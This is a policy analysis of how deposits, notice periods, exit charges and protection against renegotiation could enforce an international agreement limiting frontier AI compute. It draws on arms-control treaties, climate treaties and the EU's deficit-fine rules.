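Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without a withdrawal clause generally binds its members until they all agree to end it. There are exceptions, for instance if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or if circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks one likely change would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members. The holder of the deposits could hardly be expected to resolve a dispute over whether an exception applies before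 deciding whom to pay.

### How a free exit defeats the deposit

Suppose A can withdraw at any time and get an immediate refund, and B needs four months to restart its own frontier work. Payoffs build up evenly over the year. With four months of the last year left, A withdraws, collects its deposit and exceeds the limit. B can't respond before the term ends, so A gets 3.33 in those months instead of 2.

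If B needs a whole year to respond, A can leave on the first day of the last year and gain the full 4, as if it had never paid a deposit. A larger deposit makes no difference, because A gets all of it back. A could also secretly exceed the limit, then withdraw if it heard that inspectors were coming.

Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, a year before the first commitment period ended. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said Kyoto would have meant sending $14 billion abroad, or $1,600 for every Canadian family. Hovi and colleagues point out that leaving cost Canada little or nothing. They suggest that a country should forfeit some or all of its deposit when it withdraws.

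The agreement can also close the loophole without forfeiture, by requiring A to keep the limit for a notice period at least as long as B needs to respond. When A is free to use more compute, so is B, and A gets the 0 of an open race instead of 10. If the notice period is too short, A can still gain from leaving. Suppose A has already built the data centers it needs, B would take 12 months to match them, and the notice period is four months. In the last year of the term, A would have eight months alone above the limit, worth an extra 2.67.

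The holder has to keep the deposit throughout the notice period, because nothing else deters A by then. A is already leaving, so B can't threaten to end the cooperation. The notice period therefore works like the last year of a fixed term. With the moderate standard of proof and a refund after a year, the deposit has to exceed 11.1. The holder should also keep it until inspectors have checked the final weeks of the notice period. If that takes another six months, the minimum rises to 11.7.

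The possibility of withdrawal is a further reason to collect instalments early. If A owed nothing until the end of year four, it could give notice in year two and exceed the limit during the notice period without losing any money.

International law already supports part of this rule. Helfer (2010) notes in *Exiting Custom* that a state remains responsible for violations that occurred before its withdrawal took effect. Some treaty obligations also continue after withdrawal. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a country leaves.

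### How long the notice should last

In a July 2026 paper, Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on how fast a state can build a data center. In the paper's scenario, a state outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build the facilities. A member that sees this should be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead. The fastest frontier data center so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site is due to take 12. Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*.

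The recommendation assumes that members can neither prevent outsiders from adding compute nor reliably foresee it. It also assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data center contributes to a current frontier run, and that building times stay the same. Building times could become shorter if the agreement restricts smaller facilities, which are easier to build. A 10-megawatt facility can pass a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so under that ceiling the time needed to build a gigawatt site is a poor guide to how fast a party could respond.

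The larger problem for a deposit scheme is that the notice period has two conflicting purposes. A member that fears an outsider wants the period to be shorter than the outsider's building time, while one that fears being overtaken by a departing member wants it to be longer than its own building time. Four months is a cautious choice for the first purpose because no one has built faster, but for the second it would be reckless to assume that B could build that quickly.

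A twelve-month withdrawal period, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, is safer for B. The parties could shorten it to four months if the adjudicator confirmed that an outsider was building a facility large enough to exceed the limit. B would probably not object, because B would have as much reason as A to worry about the outsider, and the limit would stop binding both on the same day.

### How arms treaties handle exit

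The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. Like a compute limit, it required each side to give up a possible military advantage. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the following June. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defenses against missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed. Neither Russia nor any court had the power to reject these reasons.

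The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, has a similar clause. A member must give three months' notice and explain the extraordinary events to the other members and the United Nations Security Council. (Finke gives the period as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets it at three.)

North Korea is the only country to have used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced its immediate withdrawal, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many members don't recognize the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. As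 Scher and colleagues concede, these measures did not stop the weapons program.

If a deposit had been at stake, North Korea, as a former member, would have claimed a refund from the holder, and the other parties would have demanded forfeiture. A compute agreement can prevent some of this confusion by requiring a party that cancels its withdrawal notice to give a new one, with a full notice period, if it later decides to leave. The refund should also depend on a final inspection, so that the holder can refuse to pay without first deciding whether the party has legally left.

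A party may also stop cooperating without leaving. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and alleged that the United States had violated it. Under a deposit scheme, the adjudicator should treat a suspension that keeps inspectors out as a refusal of inspection. Otherwise a party could get the benefits of leaving without giving notice.

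When one of only two parties leaves, the agreement should end for both. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of five countries' navies, likewise ended for every member if one withdrew. Japan gave the required two years' notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

### Four refund rules

The notice prevents A from profiting at B's expense when it leaves, but it doesn't discourage A from leaving. The parties could do that by charging a party that withdraws, and there are four main options:

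- **Full refund after notice:** the party loses nothing.
- **Shrinking loss:** the party loses part of its deposit, and less of it for every year it has complied.
- **Total loss:** the party loses everything, as a player does in Salizzoni and colleagues' model when it misses an instalment.
- **Refund for a stated cause:** the party loses everything unless the adjudicator accepts its reason for leaving.

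To compare the rules, suppose A and B have each deposited 12 for a five-year agreement with 12 months' notice. Two years have passed, so if A gives notice now, both parties are free in years four and five. Under the shrinking rule, a party that withdraws loses 6 in the first year and 1.2 less for each completed year, so A would lose 3.6 now. A party that breaches the agreement would still forfeit the whole 12. The discount factor is 0.9, the holder pays enough interest on the deposits to make up for the wait, and there are no false alarms.

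A might want to leave for three reasons. It may suspect that B is secretly exceeding the limit. It may have a new government that expects to be better off by 2 a year in an open race than under the limit. Or it may have discovered that the limit is pointless, perhaps because better algorithms have made compute less important, and that it leaves A worse off by 1 a year.

| Rule | A's loss if it leaves | A suspects B | A has a new government | The limit is pointless |
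|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 0 | Leaves if it thinks a breach is more than 67 percent likely | Leaves | Leaves |
| Shrinking loss | 3.6 | Leaves above 90 percent | Stays, but only just | Stays |
| Total loss | 12 | Stays even if certain | Stays | Stays |
| Stated cause | 0 or 12 | Leaves if the adjudicator accepts its evidence | Stays | Leaves if the adjudicator agrees |

**A suspects B.** If A is sure that B is cheating, staying for the last two years costs A about 5.1 in today's money. If leaving forfeits the whole deposit, it costs 12, so A stays and either lets B cheat or cheats too. Requiring A to state a cause for leaving is of limited help, because if A could prove the breach, B would already have lost its deposit and A would not need to ask for its own back. An accusation alone can't be enough either, because any party can make one. The United States cited Russian violations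 when it left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, and Russia made similar accusations when it suspended New START. The adjudicator could instead accept something easier to prove than the breach itself, such as B's repeated refusal to admit inspectors.

The holder could also set A's exit charge aside for a few years and return it if the adjudicator later found that B had cheated first. If a real breach had an even chance of being discovered, this would lower the 90 percent in the table to about 81.

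**A has a new government.** Leaving is worth about 3.4 to the new government, slightly less than the 3.6 it would lose under the shrinking rule. But a government that stays only because of the money may not comply. Under total loss, leaving honestly forfeits 12, while exceeding the limit in secret forfeits 6 on average if the detection probability is 0.5, so cheating is cheaper. Hovi and colleagues expected a similar problem in climate treaties, arguing that discouraging withdrawal would increase the need to enforce compliance. To avoid this problem, the exit charge has to be well below the detection probability times the deposit, as it is under the shrinking rule after the first year or two.

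Even without forfeiture, a long notice period may delay some new governments' withdrawals until they are about to leave office. Gilson (2025), in *The Paris Climate Deal Gives Countries Options*, recounts how President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The treaty's waiting periods delayed the exit until the end of his term in 2020, and President Biden rejoined a few months later. Trump announced a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in 2025. Under a total-loss rule, the United States would probably not have rejoined, because it would already have forfeited one deposit and would have had to pay another, which it could lose in a later withdrawal.

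If A wants to withdraw because the limit is pointless and B agrees, the two can end the agreement by consent and get full refunds. If B disagrees, or pretends to, A is stuck under both the shrinking and total-loss rules. A would pay B up to 1.7 for its consent, so B has a motive to pretend. An independent judgment of whether the limit still served a purpose would be useful. Finke proposes a new organization that would spend the agreement's first five years working out when it is safe to relax the limit, and the same body could make this judgment. Members would have to trust it, and Finke doubts that governments would readily hand such a decision to a panel of experts.

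The best of these rules for a compute agreement is probably a small loss that shrinks over time and that the adjudicator can waive for a few causes named in advance. However, if the temptation to exceed the limit grows every year, the cost of leaving falls just as leaving becomes more attractive. A flat charge would avoid this problem but would reward parties less for years of compliance.

### Whether leaving should be expensive

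If A can withdraw with a full refund after giving 12 months' notice, it never commits to the limit for more than the next 12 months. B may be unwilling to close laboratories or let its researchers go in return for such a short commitment. If it does so anyway, it will take longer to restart, and after a few years 12 months' notice may no longer give it enough time.

Scher and colleagues also worry that one departure would lead to others, and their draft makes leaving very hard. During the notice period, the departing state must remove its large chip clusters from its territory or disable them. After that, the remaining parties may still use sabotage or military force if it tries to develop superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest parties could go further, for instance by installing switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

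If it worked, requiring a departing state to dismantle its chips first would protect the other parties much better than any exit charge. But a superpower that is leaving in order to race is very unlikely to comply, and the threat to attack its chips may not be credible. An exit charge is a much smaller burden on the departing state, and the holder of the deposit already has the money.

One objection is that states won't join an agreement that is expensive to leave. If A thinks there is a 20 percent chance it will want to leave at the point described above, total loss adds 2.4 to the expected cost of joining, compared with 0.72 for the shrinking rule. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* predicts that governments will see penalties for staying out or leaving as less legitimate than penalties for breaking the rules, because they interfere with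 a state's choice of whether to take part. But a party to a compute agreement would have accepted the exit charge when it joined, which makes the charge easier to defend than tariffs on a country that never signed.

Governments may also be bad at predicting whether they will want to leave. When countries negotiated Kyoto's penalties, the United States and Canada both favored strict enforcement, apparently because they expected other countries to be penalized. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada left.

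A more serious objection is that an exit charge can trap a party in a failing agreement. Finke argues that a state is more likely to break an agreement that takes away too much of its sovereignty, and counts a plausible way out as part of that sovereignty. The objection applies to a rule that takes the whole deposit on exit, because leaving honestly then costs more than cheating. It applies less to a small charge that the deposit holder returns if a rival turns out to have cheated. Each government then still decides for itself whether extraordinary events justify leaving, as it does under the arms treaties, and the adjudicator decides only whether that government gets all its money back.

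The forfeited money should not go to the other parties, because one party would then profit from making the agreement intolerable for another. If the parties can't agree on an exit charge, they can instead refund the deposit in full after a long notice period. This would let an unhappy government end the agreement without letting it overtake the others while they were still keeping the limit.

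## Renegotiation after a breach

A party that the adjudicator has found in breach can ask the others to change the rules and return its deposit. Suppose A has exceeded the limit and makes this argument to B:

1. The breach has already happened, and taking A's money won't undo it.
2. A and B made the agreement, so together they can amend it.
3. Both would gain from an amendment, because A would get its money back and B would get A's promise to keep the limit from now on.

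B may well accept. But if A can predict this before exceeding the limit, it expects to get its deposit back whatever it does, so the deposit no longer deters it.

A subgame perfect equilibrium can still have this problem because the definition only rules out gains from one party changing its plan at a time. A gains nothing by dropping the threat to race forever after a breach on its own, but if A and B drop it together and return to the limit, each gets a stream worth 60 instead of 0.

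### Penalties the victim wants to impose

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) doubted that players would carry out a punishment that hurts all of them. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the situations it can lead to is worse for every player than another. The threat to race forever fails this test because the same equilibrium also includes keeping the limit, which both parties prefer.

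Their solution for the prisoner's dilemma is that the cheat cooperates for a while and the victim defects. In the two-party example, A would keep to the limit for a year after its breach while B exceeded it, and then both would keep to it again. In the year of punishment, A gets −3 and B gets 10. That is 4 more than B would get by forgiving A, so B has no reason to cancel the punishment.

A also has a reason to accept the punishment. At a discount factor of 0.9, accepting is worth −3 + 0.9 × 60 = 51. Refusing is worth 0.9 × 51 = 45.9, because A gets 0 this year and faces the same punishment next year. A breach followed by the punishment is worth 10 + 0.9 × 51 = 55.9, less than the 60 from keeping the limit, so one year of punishment is enough to deter A.

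The prisoner's dilemma is a favorable case for cooperation that survives renegotiation. If two firms compete on price, Farrell and Maskin find that collusion survives only when each firm gets almost a third of the profits. In a variant of stone-paper-scissors, no cooperation survives. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, corrected a mistake in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's main theorem by making its conditions slightly stricter. The figures for A and B don't depend on that proof.

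Economists disagree about how to define renegotiation-proofness. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls the satisfactory treatment of renegotiation a longstanding challenge. But most definitions assume that players won't carry out a punishment if they can agree on a credible alternative they all prefer.

For a compute limit, this punishment has the same defect as other retaliation in kind, because B uses more compute. If that might give B a lasting lead, A would be unwise to accept the punishment. Paying A's deposit to B gives B the same reason to carry out the punishment, without B using extra compute.

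### Why more parties make forgiveness likelier

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, applied renegotiation-proofness to treaties. He argues that because diplomats meet face to face, they should be able to avoid any outcome that all their countries dislike. This helps them reach agreements, but it also limits the punishments they can credibly threaten.

He uses a strategy called Getting-Even, in which a country that has cheated must cooperate while the others defect, until they are even. In one of his examples, a country that cooperates gives up 4 and provides a benefit of 3 to every country, including itself. With two countries, each gets 2 if both cooperate. If one cheats and then cooperates to make amends, the other gets 3 if it punishes the cheater by defecting and 2 if it forgives and cooperates, so it punishes.

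When three countries all cooperate, each gets a payoff of 5. If one cheats, the other two can punish it by not cooperating while it cooperates, but then they get only 3 each. Both would rather forgive it and return to full cooperation. A country can predict this before it cheats, so the treaty can't hold all three to full cooperation.

In general, let c be the cost of cooperating, d the benefit that each cooperating country gives to every country that cooperates, and b the benefit it gives to every country that defects. Countries that punish get b each, and countries that forgive get dN − c, where N is the number of countries. Full cooperation therefore survives renegotiation only if

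N ≤ (b + c) / d.

This limit is 2 in the example above, but 150 when b = d = 1 and c = 149. But each of the 150 countries then bears a cost of 149 for a net gain of only 1 from full cooperation. Barrett concludes that treaties can sustain full cooperation among many countries only when the total gain is small. The renegotiation-proof model in his earlier *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) gave a similar result.

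A deposit can relax this limit because the innocent countries don't have to stop cooperating to punish the cheat. In the three-country example, a country gets 6 by defecting alone and 5 by cooperating, so the temptation is 1. Suppose the cheat forfeits a deposit of 1.5 and the other two split it, getting 0.75 each. All three can still cooperate next year if the cheat pays a new deposit. The innocent countries therefore no longer gain by forgiving the cheat.

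### Where the forfeited money goes

The argument depends on who receives the forfeited deposit. Salizzoni and colleagues leave this open, suggesting either the other players or the intermediary. The choice makes no difference in their model, because the intermediary always follows the refund rule, but it matters a great deal if the parties can tell the intermediary to return the deposit.

Published work on deposits does not appear to include the following calculation, which applies a simple bargaining rule to the two-party example. It assumes that:

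- detection is certain and the refund involves no wait;
- all the parties must agree to cancel a forfeiture;
- if they cancel it, they divide the money equally;
- nobody worries that leniency will encourage later breaches.

Suppose A has deposited 5 and exceeds the limit in the last year. If the holder must destroy the money or give it to an outsider, A and B can agree to cancel the forfeiture and split the 5 equally. A then loses only 2.5 for a breach that gained it 4, so it does better by exceeding the limit.

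If n parties divide the money equally, the violator recovers D/n of a deposit D. It still loses the rest, so the deposit deters a breach if

D − D/n > 4, or D > 4n / (n − 1).

The deposit must exceed 8 for two parties, 6 for three and 5 for five. The required deposit falls as the number of parties rises because the violator has to share the money with more of them.

The equal split matters as much as the number of parties. If A could bargain for 80 percent of the money, a two-party deposit would have to exceed 20. If B returned all of it to restore good relations, no deposit would be large enough.

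If A's deposit goes to B instead, cancelling the forfeiture gives A 5 and costs B 5. They have no shared gain to divide, so B refuses. Any deposit above 4 is then enough, as it was before the parties could renegotiate.

False alarms and a delayed refund change the comparison somewhat. The table uses the same detection probability (0.5), false-alarm probability (0.1) and discount factor (0.9) as the one-year agreement. It assumes both parties face the same chance of a false alarm.

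| What happens to a forfeited deposit | Smallest deposit that deters | Average cost to a compliant party |
|---|---|---|
| It goes to an outsider, and the parties cannot cancel this | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| It would go to an outsider, but the parties cancel and split it | 22.2 | 2.2 |
| It goes to the other party | 11.1 | 1.1 |

The average cost is lowest when a forfeited deposit goes to the other party, because A is as likely to receive B's deposit by mistake as to lose its own. Two parties that expect to split forfeited deposits equally could also deposit twice as much. This would hardly change the average cost, but they would have to raise the extra money and trust a holder with it.

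### When the violator can threaten to race

Paying the forfeited deposit to B removes the shared gain from saving the money, but B may have other reasons to be lenient. Suppose A is the leader from an earlier example, where an open race would give A 4 and B 0. A breaks a two-year agreement in the first year and forfeits 5 to B. With no deposit left to lose, A can threaten to race in the second year unless B returns some of the money.

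If A and B race in the second year, A gets 4 and B gets 0. If they return to the limit, each gets 6, for a joint gain of 8. An equal split gives each side 4 more than it would get by racing, so A should end up with 8, which means B pays back 2 of the deposit A forfeited. A has then lost only 3 for a breach that gained it 4. To deter A, the deposit has to exceed 6, or 12 if the money would go to an outsider unless A and B made a deal.

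One remedy is to hold a separate deposit for each remaining year. If A forfeits its first-year deposit but still has one at risk for the second, racing would cost it that deposit too, so its threat to race is much weaker. This ties up more money. A cheaper version withholds A's second-year deposit until A has settled the first forfeiture, but it depends on A having paid in early.

### The danger of paying the victim

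A party that receives a rival's deposit profits from a finding of breach, even a false one. Suppose B could raise the chance of a false finding against A from 10 to 20 percent by planting misleading evidence. If the deposit were 12 and B had to wait a year for it, B would gain about 1.1 on average. The planted evidence would also raise the smallest deposit that deters a breach from 11.1 to 14.8.

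B might even want A to commit a real breach. When A exceeds the limit, B gets −3 instead of 6. If B then receives A's deposit of 12, it ends up with 9, 3 more than when both comply. B could leak false reports that it was racing, hoping that A would exceed the limit in response. Or one of B's companies could rent chips in A for an illegal run, hoping that the adjudicator would blame A for failing to report it.

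The agreement could pay B no more than the 9 it loses from A's breach and send the other 3 elsewhere. B would then gain nothing by provoking a breach, though it would still gain from a false finding that A had breached. Putting B's own deposit at risk if it fabricates evidence would help with both problems.

Naming an outsider as the recipient does not remove B's motive if A and B can agree to cancel the payment. With a deposit of 5, B would collect 2.5 for agreeing to cancel. With the deposit of 8 needed to deter A, B would collect 4, the same amount it would get from a deposit of 4 paid directly to it. B gains whatever A loses unless some of the money goes to neither of them.

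### Keeping the parties from cancelling a forfeiture

An independent adjudicator prevents B from declaring a breach just to get the money, but it cannot by itself prevent A and B from making a deal. They could settle before it rules, or accept the ruling and then tell the holder to ignore it. The adjudicator should therefore be able to keep investigating after B drops its complaint, and its finding should bind the holder directly.

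The parties could go further and give up all power to instruct the holder. McEvoy argues that a deposit system makes penalties credible, and that seems right if the holder pays out regardless of what the parties later say. Once an outsider has the money, A and B have nothing left to divide. A short interval between the finding and the payment also helps, because the parties could use that time to cancel the forfeiture, but a party needs enough time to appeal.

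A holder may find joint pressure much harder to resist than pressure from one side. If A alone demands its money back, B will object and may support the holder, but if both demand that the holder repay A, it has to defy every government that created it. A holder facing the United States and China together could easily be more lenient than the one-year example allows.

An outside beneficiary with a veto would at least side with the holder. Suppose the agreement gives forfeited deposits to a fund for countries outside it and requires the fund's consent to cancel a forfeiture. Cancelling would give A and B 5 to share and cost the fund 5, so the three would gain nothing jointly. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers some support for this arrangement. Under it, parties that grant another state a right cannot revoke it without that state's consent if they intended it to be irrevocable.

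Choosing a beneficiary for forfeited deposits is difficult. The inspectorate would be a bad choice because it would earn money by finding breaches. A large international charity would also be a bad choice if A and B are major donors, because they could recover the money by cutting their donations by the same amount. The best beneficiary would not depend on the parties, would have no role in collecting evidence, and would be better off when the parties keep the limit.

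The agreement could also delay any pardon and let each party revoke it in the meantime. Farrell and Maskin describe a similar idea from Peter DeMarzo, whose version of the theory lets any player insist at any time on returning to the original plan. Suppose B offers to return A's money after a year of good behavior. If B can change its mind at the end of that year, A has little reason to trust the offer. The right to revoke works when B wants renewed cooperation, but less well when B will receive half the money, because B then has its own reason to let the pardon take effect.

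For two rivals, the safest arrangement is probably to send forfeited money to an outsider who must consent before they can cancel a forfeiture. If they can't find a suitable outsider, they could pay the victim up to the amount of its loss and rely on a strong adjudicator to reject false accusations. An outsider without a veto is the worst of the three options because the accuser can still profit from an accusation and the accused can recover part of its deposit.

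A complete ban on pardons would go too far, because new evidence might show that the accused party had complied, or the breach might turn out to be a clerical error. The adjudicator can correct such mistakes on appeal without letting the parties bargain over them.

### When every party wants to abandon the limit

Deposits do little to stop the parties from abandoning the limit together. Suppose a discovery makes an open race worth 8 a year to both A and B, while keeping the limit is still worth 6. Both want to race, and under the rules for termination by consent they can end the agreement and collect full refunds, however large the deposits are.

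Abandoning the limit together would be more expensive if the parties could not instruct the holder of the deposits. If A and B each had 12 at stake and would lose it by exceeding the limit even with the other's consent, neither would gain by racing for 2 more that year. But a deposit can't prevent them from abandoning the limit, because they could let the agreement expire, accept the loss if the race became valuable enough, or jointly force the holder to pay.

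Few governments would agree even to that, because it would give an outsider the power to prevent two sovereign states from ending their own agreement. The outsider could use this power to block a mistaken joint decision, but might also use it to block a sensible one, such as a decision to end a limit that had become pointless.

The people harmed by joint abandonment may have no say in it. The payoffs in the example cover only what A and B care about, but an AI disaster could hurt people everywhere. The problem is larger in an agreement between companies, because the public bears most of the danger while the companies would receive most of the profits. Even if diplomats choose what is best for their own countries, as Barrett assumes, that does not protect countries outside the treaty.

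The agreement could at least require a public notice period before termination by consent takes effect, which would give other governments time to object, offer the parties an incentive to continue, or prepare for a race. Termination should also leave earlier forfeitures in place. Otherwise A and B could respond to a breach by ending the agreement, collecting both deposits, and signing a new agreement the next day.

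### Deposits in the European Union's fiscal rules

The European Union has tried to use deposits to discipline its member governments. Under rules adopted in 1997, a euro country that failed to correct a deficit above 3 percent of GDP could be required to place a deposit with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The deposit would earn no interest and would normally become a fine after two years if the deficit was still too large. The fine would go to the other euro countries that did not have excessive deficits.

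In November 2003 the Commission asked the Council, made up of the member governments' ministers, to give France and Germany formal notice to reduce their deficits. Formal notice was the last step before sanctions, and the proposal did not win a majority. According to Mondaq's *ECJ Overturns Council Suspension of Deficit Proceedings Against Germany and France* (2004), the ministers instead welcomed the two countries' promises to bring their deficits below 3 percent in 2005 and suspended the proceedings while they waited for results.

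The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice annulled the suspension of the excessive deficit procedure against Germany and France (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). The court held that it could not consider the Commission's complaint about the Council's failure to give notice. Agence Europe's *Court cancels text suspending excessive deficit procedure against Germany and France* (2004) reported that the Council had no right to replace the treaty's rules with an "alternative procedure". But King's *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* (2004) observed that the ruling appeared to leave the Council free to ignore the Commission's recommendations. Governments could still stop the procedure by refusing to vote for the next step.

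The 2003 case is an imperfect test of the bargaining example because no deposit was yet at stake, but it does show that giving fines to the other parties may not make them enforce the rules strictly. A government that expects to run an excessive deficit one day may value a lenient precedent more than its share of a fine. If every member is equally likely to pay and to receive fines, the fines cancel out over time, so punishing another member creates conflict without lasting financial gain.

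After the euro debt crisis, the EU tried to take this decision partly out of the governments' hands. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) set up three stages for euro countries, each worth 0.2 percent of the previous year's GDP:

| Stage | What leads to it | What the country pays |
|---|---|---|
| Early deviation | The country fails to act on a recommendation to correct its budget | A deposit that earns interest |
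| Excessive deficit | The country has already paid the first deposit, or has broken the rules very seriously | A deposit that earns no interest |
| No effective action | The country fails to correct the excessive deficit | A fine |

A deposit from one stage counts toward the next. At the first two stages, the country can get its deposit back by correcting the problem.

The regulation also reversed the voting rule. Previously, a minority of governments could block a penalty by withholding their votes. Now, once the Council has found that a country failed to act, the Commission recommends a penalty, which takes effect unless a qualified majority (a large weighted majority of governments) rejects it within ten days. A minority that opposes the penalty therefore has to persuade most of the other governments to reject it.

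The EU regulation on deficit fines lets the Commission recommend a smaller penalty, or none, in exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the country. In July 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had failed to take effective action on their deficits. A fine of 0.2 percent of GDP would have been about €2 billion for Spain. Both countries asked for leniency, and the Commission recommended cancelling the fines, citing their economic difficulties, their reforms and their promises to follow the rules. The Council agreed in August and gave both countries more time to reduce their deficits.

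Reversed voting could not help here, because it only limits governments' ability to block a penalty the Commission has already recommended. The power to forgive had moved from the ministers to the Commission, which was more independent but still had to work with the countries it was judging. Leniency may have been the right decision for the two countries. Portugal brought its deficit below 3 percent that year, and Spain did so in 2018. But other governments could reasonably conclude that promises would again be enough to avoid a penalty.

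The regulation also redirected fines and the interest on the second type of deposit from the countries without excessive deficits to the euro area's rescue fund. This gave the other governments less direct reason to want a fine. The fund could not veto a cancellation, and the euro governments controlled the fund anyway.

The 2024 reform instead made the fines smaller, at up to 0.05 percent of GDP for each six months until the country took effective action. By then, no country had lost money for running an excessive deficit, and the Commission had argued that governments would be more willing to impose smaller fines. This is plausible, and under a compute agreement many small forfeitures could also be easier to carry out than one large one. But their total would still have to exceed the temptation to breach, and a party that gained a decisive lead in the first six months would have little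 reason to care about later forfeitures.

The EU's experience shows the risk of letting the parties decide whether to punish one another, but it is less relevant to deposits that parties pay in advance. The EU demanded its deposits from governments that were already in fiscal trouble, so they were more like fines that might be refunded. A fine also makes a deficit worse, which gives ministers a respectable reason to waive it. That reason does not apply to compute limits, because taking money from a state that has used too much compute does not increase its compute.

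The governments in a compute agreement might also be stricter than euro governments. An excessive deficit in one euro country usually does little immediate harm to the others, whereas A's breach leaves B worse off by 9 in the example and could threaten its security. B would have a strong reason to want A punished, at least until A offered it something better.

In a compute agreement, a party should forfeit its deposit automatically once the adjudicator finds a breach, without a further vote by the parties or a recommendation from a body that can choose to be lenient. That would avoid both the deadlock of 2003 and the cancellations of 2016. But it would also make the adjudicator the obvious target for political pressure, since a government that could no longer get a penalty waived would try to prevent the finding.
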